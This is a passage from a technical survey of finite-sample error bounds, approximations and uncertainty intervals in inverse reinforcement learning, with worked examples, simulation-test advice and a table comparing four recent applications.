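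They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no estimator can improve the rate in general. The lower bound is for a slightly different target, a compatible reward R_f whose f is fixed in advance. It also assumes that the agent can move from any state to the neighbourhood of any other in one step, which rules out deterministic systems. The rate is slow in high dimensions because the estimator has to learn an arbitrary smooth policy. If the expert's policy depends on only a few features, and the analyst knows which, the number of those features replaces d.

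### Four errors when the dynamics are unknown

In practice the projection has to be estimated too, and the guarantee becomes much weaker. Belomestny and colleagues represent functions of the state with p basis functions, such as polynomials or splines, and fit the coefficients from a second, independent trajectory. The fit uses two linked sets of running estimates, one of which changes quickly and the other slowly. They split the error of the final reward into four parts:

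| Source | Size in the bound |
|---|---|
| Estimating the policy | as above, with no factor of 1/(1−γ) |
| Representing the transition law with p functions | p^(−β/d) / (1−γ) |
| Averaging over actions with the estimated policy instead of the true one | policy error × B / (1−γ)⁴ |
| Stopping the running estimates after N steps | 1/√N, times a constant that depends on p |

In this table, β is the smoothness of the transition law, and B depends on the basis functions and includes the sixteenth power of their largest combined size. For p functions that are orthonormal under the expert's visits, that power is at least p⁸. With ten such functions and two actions, B is at least 1.6 billion, and at γ = 0.95 the factor 1/(1−γ)⁴ is 160,000.

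No realistic dataset could make this bound small, but the bound does show that the procedure converges for a fixed p, up to the error in the second row. It also shows a trade-off in choosing p. In four dimensions with β = 2, doubling p reduces the second row by 29 per cent but can multiply the third by 256 or more. The true error may behave far better than the bound, but the paper is purely theoretical and gives no measurements to test this.

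### What a good fit cannot check

For any γ and λ, the formula for R_f gives a reward under which the softmax model exactly reproduces any policy that gives every action a positive probability. A high held-out likelihood is therefore evidence that the classifier predicts actions well, but not that the softmax model used in the second step is correct. If people choose out of habit or misjudge the consequences of their actions, the method still returns a precise reward, which may not be the one they are pursuing.

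Geng and colleagues tested DeepPQR under several wrong assumptions. With an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0, it did worse than treating Q as the reward. With an assumed temperature of 1 and a true one of 0.1, its error rose sharply. When the anchor action's reward is zero, the whole reward estimate scales with the assumed temperature, so the rewards in that test would be ten times too large even with a perfect policy estimate. Adversarial IRL recovered the reward better than DeepPQR when the true reward depended only on the state, so that no action had a known reward of zero.

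With 40 actions, the smallest probability cannot exceed 0.025 and will usually be much lower. Analysts commonly clip small probabilities before the second step to keep their logarithms finite, as in the GenPQR simulations, where the floor was 0.01. But clipping an anchor's probability can cause a large error in the estimated reward. Suppose the agent in the two rooms stays in B only once in a thousand steps. Clipping that probability to 0.01 changes V(B) from 69 to 46, which makes the reward for crossing from A too high by 21.

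An analyst can check for this by counting, in each region of the state space, how often the expert took the actions on which the normalisation puts weight. If the counts are low, changing μ is a better remedy than changing the clipping threshold. Refitting with a second defensible normalisation shows which conclusions depend on that choice. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus have developed debiased estimates with confidence intervals for this two-step approach, but an interval computed under one normalisation does not cover the rewards that another would select.

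## Error bounds that assume an exact solution, and what they leave out

For the two-step estimators, there are proofs that show how error in the classifier carries over to the reward. Among methods that fit a reward directly to the demonstrations, the strongest guarantee is a theorem that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour published in May 2026. It bounds the error in the reward after n demonstrated trajectories without assuming that the demonstrations reach every state. But it holds for an estimator that uses exact soft values, and the four approximations exist because those values are usually infeasible to compute.

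### The min-max loss and the likelihood

Take a task of T steps with no discounting. Let J(r) be the largest expected total of reward and entropy bonus that an agent can get from the start if the reward is r. The min-max loss of a candidate r is

L(r) = J(r) − (average total reward of the demonstrations under r)

Apart from the expert's own entropy bonus, which doesn't depend on r, this is how far the expert falls short of the soft-optimal agent. The telescoping sum from the first section gives an exact relation on any dataset:

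L(r) + average luck = λ × average negative log-likelihood of a trajectory

The luck of a trajectory is the sum of V(s′) − E[V(s′)|s,a] over its transitions. With unlimited data, luck averages zero for every reward r, so the two losses are proportional and the same rewards minimise both. The amount by which the min-max loss exceeds its lowest attainable value is then λ times the amount by which the KL divergence of the expert's trajectories from the model's exceeds its own lowest attainable value.

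With finite data and random transitions, the luck term doesn't vanish, and it changes with r because what counts as lucky depends on the candidate's values. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show the effect with a single demonstration. An agent starts in room x and has two steps, with λ = 1. In the first step, action a always leads to room y, and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. In the second step, action a earns θx in room x or θy in room y, and action b earns nothing. The demonstrator took b, landed in y and then took a. The reward in the middle row of the table is halfway between the other two.

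| Reward (θx, θy) | Min-max loss | Luck | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3) | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The negative log-likelihood is not convex, because it can be higher midway between two rewards than at either of them. A local search on it is therefore not guaranteed to find the best reward. The min-max loss is convex on every dataset.

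The luck term is also zero for rewards of the form λ log π(a|s), because all their soft values are zero. Min-max IRL over such rewards is therefore the same as fitting the policy by maximum likelihood, for any data and any transitions.

### The fast-rate theorem

The theorem concerns linear rewards θ·φ with d weights. The min-max loss then depends on the demonstrations only through their average total features. How well that average determines θ depends on the curvature of J, given by its Hessian H (the matrix of second derivatives). With one feature and λ = 1, H is the sum over steps of the expected squared change that the agent's choice of action makes to the feature's expected total.

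A feature that the agent's choices cannot affect, such as a constant reward at every step, has zero curvature, and its weight cannot be estimated from any amount of data. The theorem rules out such features by assuming positive curvature in every direction, so the selection of features serves as a normalisation.

Let θ* be the best weights with unlimited data. Once n is large enough, the estimate θ̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

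(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*) ≤ C [ d* log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(h n²) ]

Here C is a constant, B is the largest possible size of a trajectory's total features, and h is the smallest eigenvalue of H. The effective dimension d* is the trace of ΣH⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the total features across the expert's trajectories. The excess KL divergence shrinks at the same rate. The expert doesn't have to be soft-optimal for any reward in the class, though if it isn't, θ* is only the best available fit.

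Suppose each demonstration is one pull of either of two levers. Lever A pays out 60 per cent of the time and lever B 40 per cent. If a payout is worth θ = 1 and λ = 1, the agent picks A about 55 per cent of the time. Its choice moves the chance of a payout about 0.1 away from the average, so H is about 0.01. The payouts have a variance of 0.25, so d* is about 25. For large n the squared error in θ is about d*/(nH), so after 10,000 pulls the standard error is 0.5, half the true value.

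"Fast" refers to the squared error. The standard error still shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. The fast rate improves on earlier IRL results, in which the excess loss itself shrank only like 1/√n and the bound grew with the square of the horizon.

The left side of the bound multiplies the squared error by the curvature, so it can be small even when the estimate of θ is far off. In the lever example, it is only 0.0025 when θ is wrong by 0.5, because such an error hardly changes which lever the model predicts. Someone who wants to know what a payout is worth to the agent has still learned little.

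The theorem can also require a lot of data before it applies. With ten features, B = 1, λ = 1, h = 0.01, deterministic transitions and δ = 0.05, the sufficient condition in the proof is met at about 295,000 trajectories. With random transitions, the number of trajectories in the general version of this condition grows with the square of the horizon. A second version of the theorem holds for every n, but its bound is much looser. In the same example, if the weight vector can have a length of up to 5, the bound on the squared error is 400 times as large.

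### The lower bound and an open question

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no estimator can have a better rate. Even if the analyst knows that θ lies in a small neighbourhood, for large n some true θ in that neighbourhood gives an H-weighted squared error of at least cλd/n with probability one half. The constant c in the proof is about 0.00014, so the upper and lower bounds have the same rate but differ greatly in size.

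When transitions are deterministic and the expert fits the model, d* equals λd, and the two rates match up to logarithmic factors. Random transitions raise d* according to how much chance contributes to the features. In the lever example, λd is 1 and chance adds 24, so d* is 25.

Maximum likelihood avoids this penalty in the example because it uses only which lever each agent pulled, not whether the lever paid out. Its standard error after 10,000 pulls is 0.1, and the min-max estimator would need 25 times as many pulls to match it. The penalty affects most practical methods because the usual gradient, demonstrated features minus expected features, is the gradient of the min-max loss.

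The likelihood uses the data well but isn't convex, and the convex alternative, the min-max loss, can need more data than necessary. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore leave open whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable under random transitions, even when there are few states.

A partial remedy from statistics is to start from the min-max estimate and take a single Newton step on the likelihood. If the model is correct and the usual smoothness conditions hold, the result is as accurate as maximum likelihood once n is large. This guarantee is asymptotic, so it gives no error bound for a specific n.

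### When the soft values are approximate

The analysed estimator minimises J(θ) minus the demonstrated reward, with J computed exactly. This is realistic for problems with few states and a known transition law, where an optimiser can minimise the convex loss to any desired precision.

Elsewhere, the expected features that the computer compares with the demonstrations are wrong by some vector b. The estimator then matches the wrong average. A short extension of the proof shows that, near the solution,

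error in θ ≤ 1.6 × (error in the demonstrated features + size of b)

where H weights the left side and H⁻¹ the right. More demonstrations shrink only the first term in the brackets.

In the lever example, suppose a simulator overstates the overall chance of a payout by 0.01. The estimator compensates by fitting θ at about 0 instead of 1, so the model picks the two levers equally often and the agent appears not to care about payouts. Beyond 2,500 pulls, the simulator's error is larger than the standard error of the observed payout rate.

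Stopping the optimiser early is easier to handle because it leaves the objective unchanged. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat the fit as a repeated game in which one player chooses rewards and the other chooses policies. Each player's regret is how much better the best fixed choice in hindsight would have done, in total over K rounds, than the choices the player made. The excess loss of the averaged reward is at most the sum of the two regrets, divided by K.

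Existing algorithms keep both regrets to the order of √K in some settings, including problems with few states, so the excess loss is of order 1/√K. The statistical error in the loss is of order 1/n. Reducing the excess loss to that level takes about n² rounds if we ignore constants, or about a million for 1,000 demonstrations.

### Behaviour cloning has the same rate

Someone who only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour can use behaviour cloning without inferring a reward. Foster, Block and Misra analysed how much data this needs in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and the learned policy's distributions over trajectories. This is the sum, over all trajectories, of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities, and it lies between 0 and 2. If the class of policies contains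 the expert's and isn't too large, the distance shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories.

For a list of N candidate policies, a version of their argument in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's appendix gives

squared Hellinger distance ≤ 4 log(2N/δ)/n + 2 × (optimisation error)

With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.05 and an exact fit, the limit is 0.042. The horizon doesn't appear in the formula, though it can affect the limit through N if the policy can differ at every step.

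For policies that are log-linear in d features, the rate is d/n, the same as for IRL with d reward features and deterministic transitions. The choice between the policy class and the reward class then depends on which one contains the expert. A driver who weighs speed against comfort may have a simple reward but a complicated policy, since the best steering angle depends on everything nearby. Another expert may follow a simple rule that no reward in the chosen class explains.

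Knowing the transition law can also help IRL directly. If the reward used to evaluate the imitator belongs to the fitted class, the loss in value depends only on how precisely the demonstrations determine the average features, plus a term for the entropy bonus. The imitator doesn't have to match the expert's whole distribution over trajectories.

The error in the reward can still be large when the Hellinger distance is small. Suppose the expert takes some action once in a thousand visits, while the fitted policy takes it once in a million. In a one-step problem with two actions, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.0009, but the provisional reward λ log π for that action is too low by 6.9λ. The fast-rate theorem limits such errors because it assumes only d weights, which tie the rare action's reward to the rewards of more common actions.

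### Bounds on the whole set of feasible rewards

A separate line of work estimates every reward that explains the expert instead of selecting one. It generally assumes that the expert is exactly optimal, with no entropy bonus, and calls a reward feasible if the expert's policy is optimal for it. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the feasible rewards for a task of T steps as

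R(s,a) = V(s) − E[V(s′) | s,a] − A(s,a)

All the quantities may differ from step to step. V can be any function of the state, and A is never negative and is zero for every action the expert takes. The formula resembles the one for compatible rewards, with A in place of the log-probabilities. It depends on the expert's policy only through which actions the expert takes, not how often it takes them.

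The learner in this work doesn't receive recorded trajectories. It may choose any state, action and step, and it gets back a sampled next state and an action that the expert would take there. The error is the largest distance from a reward in either the true or the estimated set to its nearest neighbour in the other. With S states, A actions and rewards between −1 and 1, Metelli and colleagues prove that an error of ε takes on the order of

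T³ S A (log(1/δ) + S) / ε²

samples in the worst case, and that sampling everything equally often achieves this up to logarithms.

The constants are again far apart. For 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 9 million samples and the upper bound is about 4 trillion, even if the learner already knows the expert's policy.

Metelli and colleagues introduced the explicit formula for discounted problems in 2021. Later papers changed what the learner can observe. In Lindner and colleagues (2022), the learner has to reach states by acting instead of choosing them freely. Zhao and colleagues (2023) used fixed datasets and estimated a mapping from values and advantages to rewards. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) describes the feasible set as the image of this mapping.

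*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) also uses fixed data, which may leave parts of the environment unseen. Suppose the data include no crossings of a bridge. Some rewards make the expert optimal whatever happens on the bridge, and others do so only if it is dangerous. The paper therefore estimates a smaller set inside the feasible set and a larger one around it. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), these are the tightest such sets learnable from the data.

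Guarantees for the whole set don't automatically carry over to a restricted one. Metelli and colleagues give an example with rewards that depend only on the state. Suppose the expert always takes an action that leads to a good state 51 per cent of the time and to a bad state otherwise, while the other action leads to each state half the time. The expert's choice then implies that the good state's reward is at least as high as the bad state's. If the 51 per cent chance is estimated as 49 per cent, the same choice implies that the good state's reward is at most as high.

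A true reward of 1 for the good state and −1 for the bad one is then at a distance of 1 from the nearest reward in the estimated set. This distance stays the same however close the two transition laws are, as long as the estimate is on the wrong side of 50 per cent. If the reward could also depend on the action, the learner could explain the choice by a small bonus for the action itself, and the error would stay small.

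Metelli and colleagues also ask how an error bound on the set relates to the single reward an algorithm picks from it. By definition, if the estimated and true sets are within ε of each other, any reward picked from the estimated set is within ε of some feasible reward. But that feasible reward may not be the one the same rule would pick from the true set.

### Which result covers which approximation

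The table pairs each approximation with the closest proved result among those discussed so far. The search for results wasn't exhaustive, so a theorem may exist even where a cell is empty.

| Approximation | Closest proved result | Main assumptions | Error that remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value iteration | Fast-rate theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour; iteration guarantees of Zeng and colleagues | Linear reward and exact soft values for the first; exact policy evaluation for the second | Reward error when a network fits the values or the transition law is an estimate |
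| Local linear-quadratic model | Error bounds of Yu and Ni | Linear dynamics, quadratic cost, exactly optimal expert | Bias from curved dynamics, non-quadratic rewards and missed routes |
| Sampled partition function | Sample-size theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis | Target and proposal fixed in advance | Reward error when the same samples determine the reward and later proposals |
| Density ratio from a classifier | Convergence rates of Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan | Two fixed samples, bounded ratio, exact minimiser | Reward error when the reference policy changes and training stops early |

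Soft value iteration is the approximation whose error is closest to being fully accounted for. With few states, a known transition law and a discount factor γ below 1, the error after K sweeps shrinks like γ^K. One could convert this error into an error b in the expected features and add b to the statistical error. K would only have to grow with the logarithm of n for b to shrink as fast as the statistical error.

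*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives a bound that adds the errors from the sweeps, the regression and the policy, but it applies to the two-step method's linear equation, not to the log-sum-exp.

The entries in the second column can't be combined directly. Chatterjee and Diaconis bound the relative error of Z for a single reward, but the estimator compares many rewards and moves towards those whose Z is underestimated. Nguyen and colleagues bound the error of a ratio, but the reward depends on differences between log ratios and values.

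### Why the gap persists

An approximation usually changes which reward is best, even with unlimited data. A theorem about sampling error then shows only that the estimate converges to the best reward under the approximation. Bounding the distance between that reward and the best reward without the approximation requires a separate argument.

That argument is possible when the approximation has a setting that makes it finer. Belomestny and colleagues include a term that shrinks as they add basis functions, and Wang and colleagues let the degree of their polynomials grow. The number of sweeps K and the number of samples M are also such settings. The local linear-quadratic model has no such setting. In the quartic example with θ = 1, its estimate converges to 2, and no adjustment within the method can correct the error.

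Recovering a reward can also amplify errors. The reward is a small difference between the similar values of neighbouring states, so bounds often contain a factor of 1/(1−γ). When the transition law is known, Belomestny and colleagues avoid this factor with a projection that removes from λ log π the part of the form f(s) − γE[f(s′)|s,a].

The factor returns when the transition law is an approximation. The function f(s) − γE[f(s′)|s,a] can be as short as 1−γ times f, as it is when f is constant. A small error in the expectation can therefore turn it through a large angle. The projection then removes the wrong part, and the resulting error in the reward is at most

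(2γ/(1−γ)) × (error in the transition law) × λ log(1/α)

where α is the smallest action probability that the fitted policies allow. With γ = 0.95, α = 0.01 and λ = 1, the multiplier is 175. To guarantee a reward error below 0.1 from this source, the error in the transition law has to be below 0.0006.

Changing the samples or the classifier along with the reward creates another difficulty, because ordinary concentration bounds assume that the reward doesn't depend on the sample. The regret argument shows that a changing reward doesn't by itself prevent optimisation. Regret bounds hold even when each player reacts to the other, so the policy doesn't have to be optimal for the current reward. However, the argument assumes that the expected features of each policy are known exactly.

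For sampled features, the standard fix is a bound that holds for all candidate rewards at once. The sample must then be large enough for the reward for which the proposal is worst, which takes roughly exp(KL) samples for that reward. In the earlier two-action example, about 260 samples from the coin-tossing model were enough at θ = 0.5, but 13 million were needed at θ = 1. If the class includes both values, the bound requires the larger sample, even if the optimiser never gets near θ = 1. Restricting the class to rewards near a first estimate would help, but the proof would then have to show that the true reward is among them.

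In practice, an analyst faces several sources of error at once: the transition law is an estimate, consecutive transitions depend on each other, and the optimiser may stop at a local optimum. Each has a known treatment. For example, Belomestny and colleagues account for dependent data by including the mixing time in their bound, which in effect divides the number of transitions by the mixing time.

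Zolnouri and Cayci go further and cover several errors in one bound. Their June 2026 paper, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, estimates a linear reward from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The learner can't see the true states, so it uses a learned model of the dynamics to compute a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given the history so far. The bound on the error in the reward weights has separate terms for the number of comparisons, the error in the learned model and the regularisation.

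The difficult step is to keep the belief error from building up, because every update uses the same wrong model. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and κ_O the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_O) < 1

where α is now a rate of accumulation. They prove that the expected belief error never exceeds the error from a single update divided by 1 − α. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_O = 0.5, α is 0.5, so the accumulated error is at most twice the error from one update, however long the trajectory.

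The condition is strict. At κ_O = 0.5, it requires the next-state distributions from any two states to overlap by more than 60 per cent. Deterministic systems in which two states lead to different successors never satisfy it, because their κ_P is zero and α is therefore at least 1.

Expectation-maximisation fits the dynamics by alternating between inferring the hidden states and updating the model. Because it can stop at a local optimum, the proof assumes that it starts close enough to the truth, and shows that it then converges to within sampling error of the truth. The stages use separate samples so that their errors don't depend on each other in ways that the proof can't handle.

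So model error, accumulation over time and local optima don't rule out a finite-sample bound on a reward, at least under strong assumptions. But preference data don't require the four approximations. A person who compares two trajectories chooses between two options, so the normalising sum has only two terms and can be computed exactly. A demonstration, by contrast, is a choice among all the trajectories the expert could have taken, so its likelihood depends on the reward of every one of them.

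## Testing an estimate and putting an interval on it

Where no theorem bounds the error in an estimated reward, an analyst can measure it by simulation. The test runs the whole procedure on demonstrations from a reward that the analyst chose:

1. Choose a true reward, such as the one already fitted to the real data, and compute its soft-optimal policy as accurately as possible.
2. Simulate demonstrations from that policy in the same environment, matching the number, length and starting states of the real ones.
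3. Run the complete procedure on them, including any tuning, clipping and early stopping.
4. Apply the same normalisation to both rewards and compare them.
5. Repeat with new demonstrations, and then with a few quite different true rewards.

The simulated expert must plan with a better solver than the procedure under test. In the earlier two-option example, where the true θ is 0.01, fitting with 100 sweeps returns about 0.0158, an error of 58 per cent. If the simulated expert also plans with 100 sweeps, the two errors cancel and the fit returns about 0.01, so the test doesn't detect the error.

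### A grid of runs

If the test shows a large error, the analyst can vary the number of demonstrations and the amount of computation one at a time to see whether more of either would reduce it. For the two-option example, the table gives the root-mean-square error of the fitted θ as a percentage of its true value. These figures come from formulas, but in a real test each cell would summarise repeated simulations.

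| Observed choices | 100 sweeps | 200 sweeps | 400 sweeps | 800 sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59 | 18 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 | 58 | 16 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 58 | 15 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

With 100 sweeps, a hundred times as much data lowers the error only from 59 to 58 per cent, so almost all of the error is approximation error. With 1,000 choices, going from 400 to 800 sweeps barely lowers the error, so the remaining 7 per cent is sampling error. With 10,000 choices and 400 sweeps, both kinds of error matter, and either ten times the data or twice the sweeps lowers the total noticeably.

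Recording the average and the spread of the estimates separately makes the grid easier to read. With 10,000 choices and 400 sweeps, the estimates are 1.8 per cent too high on average and have a standard deviation of 2.3 per cent. Over twenty repetitions, the average has a standard error of 0.5 per cent, which is small enough to detect the bias. Using the same simulated datasets in every column also helps, because most of the sampling error then cancels in comparisons between columns.

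For other approximations, the columns could vary the number of sampled trajectories, the width of the grid cells or the number of training steps. If the procedure estimates Z by sampling, each repetition needs new samples, and more samples reduce the spread as well as the bias. An error that persists in the bottom right corner has a cause that neither setting affects. The reward family may be too simple, the transition model may be wrong, or the approximation, like the local linear-quadratic model, may have no setting to refine.

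Running twelve cells 20 times each takes 240 fits in total. Three cells are enough for a first answer: the actual setting, one with four times the data, and one with four times the computation. If the error comes from sampling, quadrupling the data should roughly halve it.

The true reward behind the real demonstrations is unknown, so one can only check how much the estimate changes after doubling the computation, as before, or refitting on random halves of the trajectories.

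### Scores that mislead

All compatible rewards match the policy and the held-out likelihood equally well, so neither score can single out the right one.

Correlation with the true reward depends on the normalisation, although it seems a stricter test. In the earlier two-room example, four normalisations gave four different rewards, all exactly right for the same agent. Across the four combinations of room and action, the reward that sets staying to zero has a correlation of 0.85 with the reward that averages zero under the expert's policy, 0.49 with the equal-weights reward and 0.17 with the least-squares reward. A flawless estimator could therefore score 0.17. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so a reward twice as large as the true one has a correlation of 1 with it, even though it predicts a less random agent.

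*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance, EPIC, that removes part of this dependence. EPIC strips out potential shaping (terms of the form γf(s′) − f(s)) and then computes a correlation. It still ignores scale, and it evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, which *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies as a source of inaccurate values. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that rewards for transitions that cannot happen are often arbitrary. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee that an agent optimising one reward loses little under the other.

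The best score depends on what the reward is for. Someone who wants to predict how drivers react to a closed road should close a road in the simulation and compare the predicted routes with the true ones. If the goal is to interpret the reward weights, the score should compare the estimated weights with the true ones, with the same normalisation for both and in units of λ.

### A correction for errors in the fitted policy and dynamics

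A confidence interval should describe the error for the real reward, whereas simulation measures the error for an invented one. Van der Laan and colleagues published a debiased method in December 2025 and revised it in November 2026. It gives intervals for single numbers computed from a reward, not for the whole reward function. These numbers can be the value of a fixed policy, the difference in value between two policies, or the value for an agent that replans after losing some options. Under a normalisation, they can also be average rewards or the coefficients of the best linear summary of the reward, such as the cost of replacing an engine in Rust's bus study.

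The simplest way to estimate a policy's value is to compute it directly with log π̂ as the reward, where π̂ is the policy fitted by a classifier. Errors in π̂ then carry over to the estimate. Flexible classifiers are usually regularised, and the resulting bias can shrink more slowly than 1/√n.

The correction is easiest to follow with one step and λ = 1. Suppose the policy under evaluation always takes an action that the expert takes 20 per cent of the time. Its value is log 0.2 = −1.609. A classifier that estimates the probability at 25 per cent gives log 0.25 = −1.386, which is too high by 0.223. The correction is the average over the data of

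(1 if the expert took the action, otherwise 0) / 0.25 − 1

With plenty of data, this average is 0.2/0.25 − 1 = −0.2. The corrected estimate is −1.586, with an error of 0.023. The remaining error is about half the square of the original error, so it becomes negligible much sooner as the classifier improves.

With several steps, the estimate for a policy π has three parts:

average of V̂(s₀)

\+ average of ρ(s) ( π(a|s)/π̂(a|s) − 1 )

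\+ average of ρ(s) π(a|s)/π̂(a|s) ( log π̂(a|s) + γV̂(s′) − Q̂(s,a) )

The top line averages over starting states, and the other two average over all recorded transitions. Q̂ and V̂ are the estimated values of π when the reward is log π̂. The weight ρ(s) is the discounted number of visits that π makes to s, divided by how common s is in the data. The middle line generalises the one-step correction. The bottom line uses the recorded next states to correct errors in Q̂. If ρ and π̂ were exact, this correction would on average remove any error in Q̂, including the error from stopping fitted Q-evaluation too early.

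The analyst therefore has to estimate π̂, Q̂ and ρ, which statisticians call nuisance functions because they matter only as steps towards the target. A normalised reward also requires another weighting function and the Q-function of the reference policy that defines the normalisation. For an agent that plans again, the analyst also needs its soft values and a set of weights that can be negative.

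The 95 per cent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which come from the variation between trajectories. Its coverage approaches 95 per cent as independent trajectories accumulate, under these conditions:

- The softmax model is correct and the discount factor is known.
- Every action has at least some fixed minimum probability in every state.
- The transition density also has a positive minimum, which excludes deterministic systems.
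- The nuisance functions come from different trajectories than the averages do. Cross-fitting achieves this by splitting the data into parts that take turns.
- The error in log π̂ shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), and the error in Q̂ multiplied by the errors in ρ and log π̂ shrinks faster than n^(−1/2).

The n^(−1/4) condition is hard to meet when states have many dimensions. At the rate that Belomestny and colleagues prove for smooth policies, the condition holds only if the number of dimensions is less than twice the smoothness β. With β = 2, that means fewer than four dimensions.

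Van der Laan and colleagues simulated a problem with two state variables and four actions, 300 times for each sample size. They estimated the value of a fixed policy in one design and the value for an agent that replans without one of the actions in the other.

| Transitions | Fixed policy: bias before / after correction | Coverage | New plan: bias before / after correction | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
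| 2,500 | 0.046 / 0.036 | 93.7% | 0.115 / −0.028 | 90.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.075 / 0.025 | 91.3% | 0.083 / −0.013 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.082 / 0.014 | 97.0% | 0.064 / −0.009 | 94.3% |

With 300 repetitions, the coverage figures have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow in the smaller samples and about right at 10,000 transitions. For the fixed policy, the bias of the uncorrected estimate grew from 0.046 to 0.082 with more data, while the estimate's standard deviation fell from 0.111 to 0.048. At 10,000 transitions, an interval based only on that standard deviation would contain the true value about 60 per cent of the time.

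The simulation used a classifier with exactly the right mathematical form and data consisting of independent single transitions. Both conditions were favourable, so the results don't establish how well the intervals work with a neural network or with long trajectories.

### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

The bootstrap is easier to apply. It draws n trajectories at random from the n recorded ones, allowing repeats, and refits the reward. After a few hundred rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the estimates form the interval. The bootstrap should draw whole trajectories because transitions within a trajectory depend on each other.

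This interval reflects which demonstrations happened to be recorded, but not the errors that all the refits share. In the two-option example with 1,000 choices and 100 sweeps, the interval runs from about 0.0136 to 0.0180 and excludes the true value of 0.01. The bootstrap also can't produce an action that is missing from the data. Refitting to the original data with different random seeds measures only the randomness of the optimiser and the sampler.

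Bayesian IRL multiplies a prior over rewards by the likelihood of the demonstrations to get a posterior. Compatible rewards have the same likelihood, so their relative probabilities come entirely from the prior. The posterior therefore includes the ambiguity that a bootstrap under one normalisation leaves out. However, the prior determines how widely the posterior spreads across compatible rewards, and more demonstrations in the same environment do not reduce that spread.

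Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use the posterior to judge a policy. They draw rewards from it to bound the policy's loss, which is how much worse the policy does than the best one under the expert's unknown reward. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accounts for the number of draws being finite. For a 95 per cent confidence bound on the 95th percentile of the loss, it uses the 98th smallest of 100 sampled losses instead of the 95th. The formula assumes independent draws, but successive draws from the usual samplers are correlated.

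The accuracy of the posterior depends on the likelihood and on the method used to approximate the posterior. If the likelihood uses 100 sweeps, the posterior in the two-option example concentrates around 0.0158. Variational methods add another error because they replace the posterior with a simpler distribution. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two such methods with a long sampling run on 100 small gridworlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps. The older method, AVRIL, gave 90 per cent intervals that were too narrow and means too close to the prior. The new method, QVIRL, gave intervals as well calibrated as those from sampling.

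A recovery test can check any Bayesian interval. The analyst draws true rewards from the prior, simulates demonstrations for each and counts how often the interval contains the true reward. *Amortized Posteriors for Estimation of Material Constitutive Parameters from Multimodal Measurements* (2026) uses a version of this test, simulation-based calibration, outside IRL. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) explains that the test detects approximation error because an exact posterior always has the right coverage when the data come from its own model. With 100 simulations, a correct 90 per cent interval should contain the true reward about 90 times, with a standard deviation of 3. An interval that repeats the prior also passes, so the interval's width matters too.

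| Interval | What it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased | Sampling error, with a correction for first-order errors in the fitted policy and values | A wrong behavioural model, discount factor or normalisation, and nuisance functions that converge too slowly |
| Bootstrap | Variation due to the choice of demonstrations | Bias shared by all refits, unseen actions and other compatible rewards |
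| Bayesian | Sampling error and the ambiguity between compatible rewards, weighted by the prior | Errors in the likelihood, in the approximate posterior and in the behavioural model |

### Four applications

Recent applications differ widely in what they report. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, November 2026) estimated what payment fraudsters prefer. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024, published at a 2025 conference) and *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) recovered rewards from language models. Van der Laan and colleagues applied their method to survey data on medical care and contraception.

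| Study | Data | Repetition | Computation | Uncertainty about the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Fraud cases among the training part of 3.46 million labelled payment sequences | Seeds mentioned, number not given | Alternating reward and policy updates | No intervals on the weights |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 1,500 training sentences | 15 seeds for the toxicity results | 60 passes, training one linear layer | Comparison of rewards from different passes |
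| Bou and colleagues | Pairs of texts, in five rounds | 5 runs of the final policy training | 3,000 optimisation steps per round | Variational posterior |
| Van der Laan and colleagues | 731 illness episodes; 2,104 couples | Cross-fitting, several discount factors | Flexible estimates of policy and values | 95 per cent debiased intervals |

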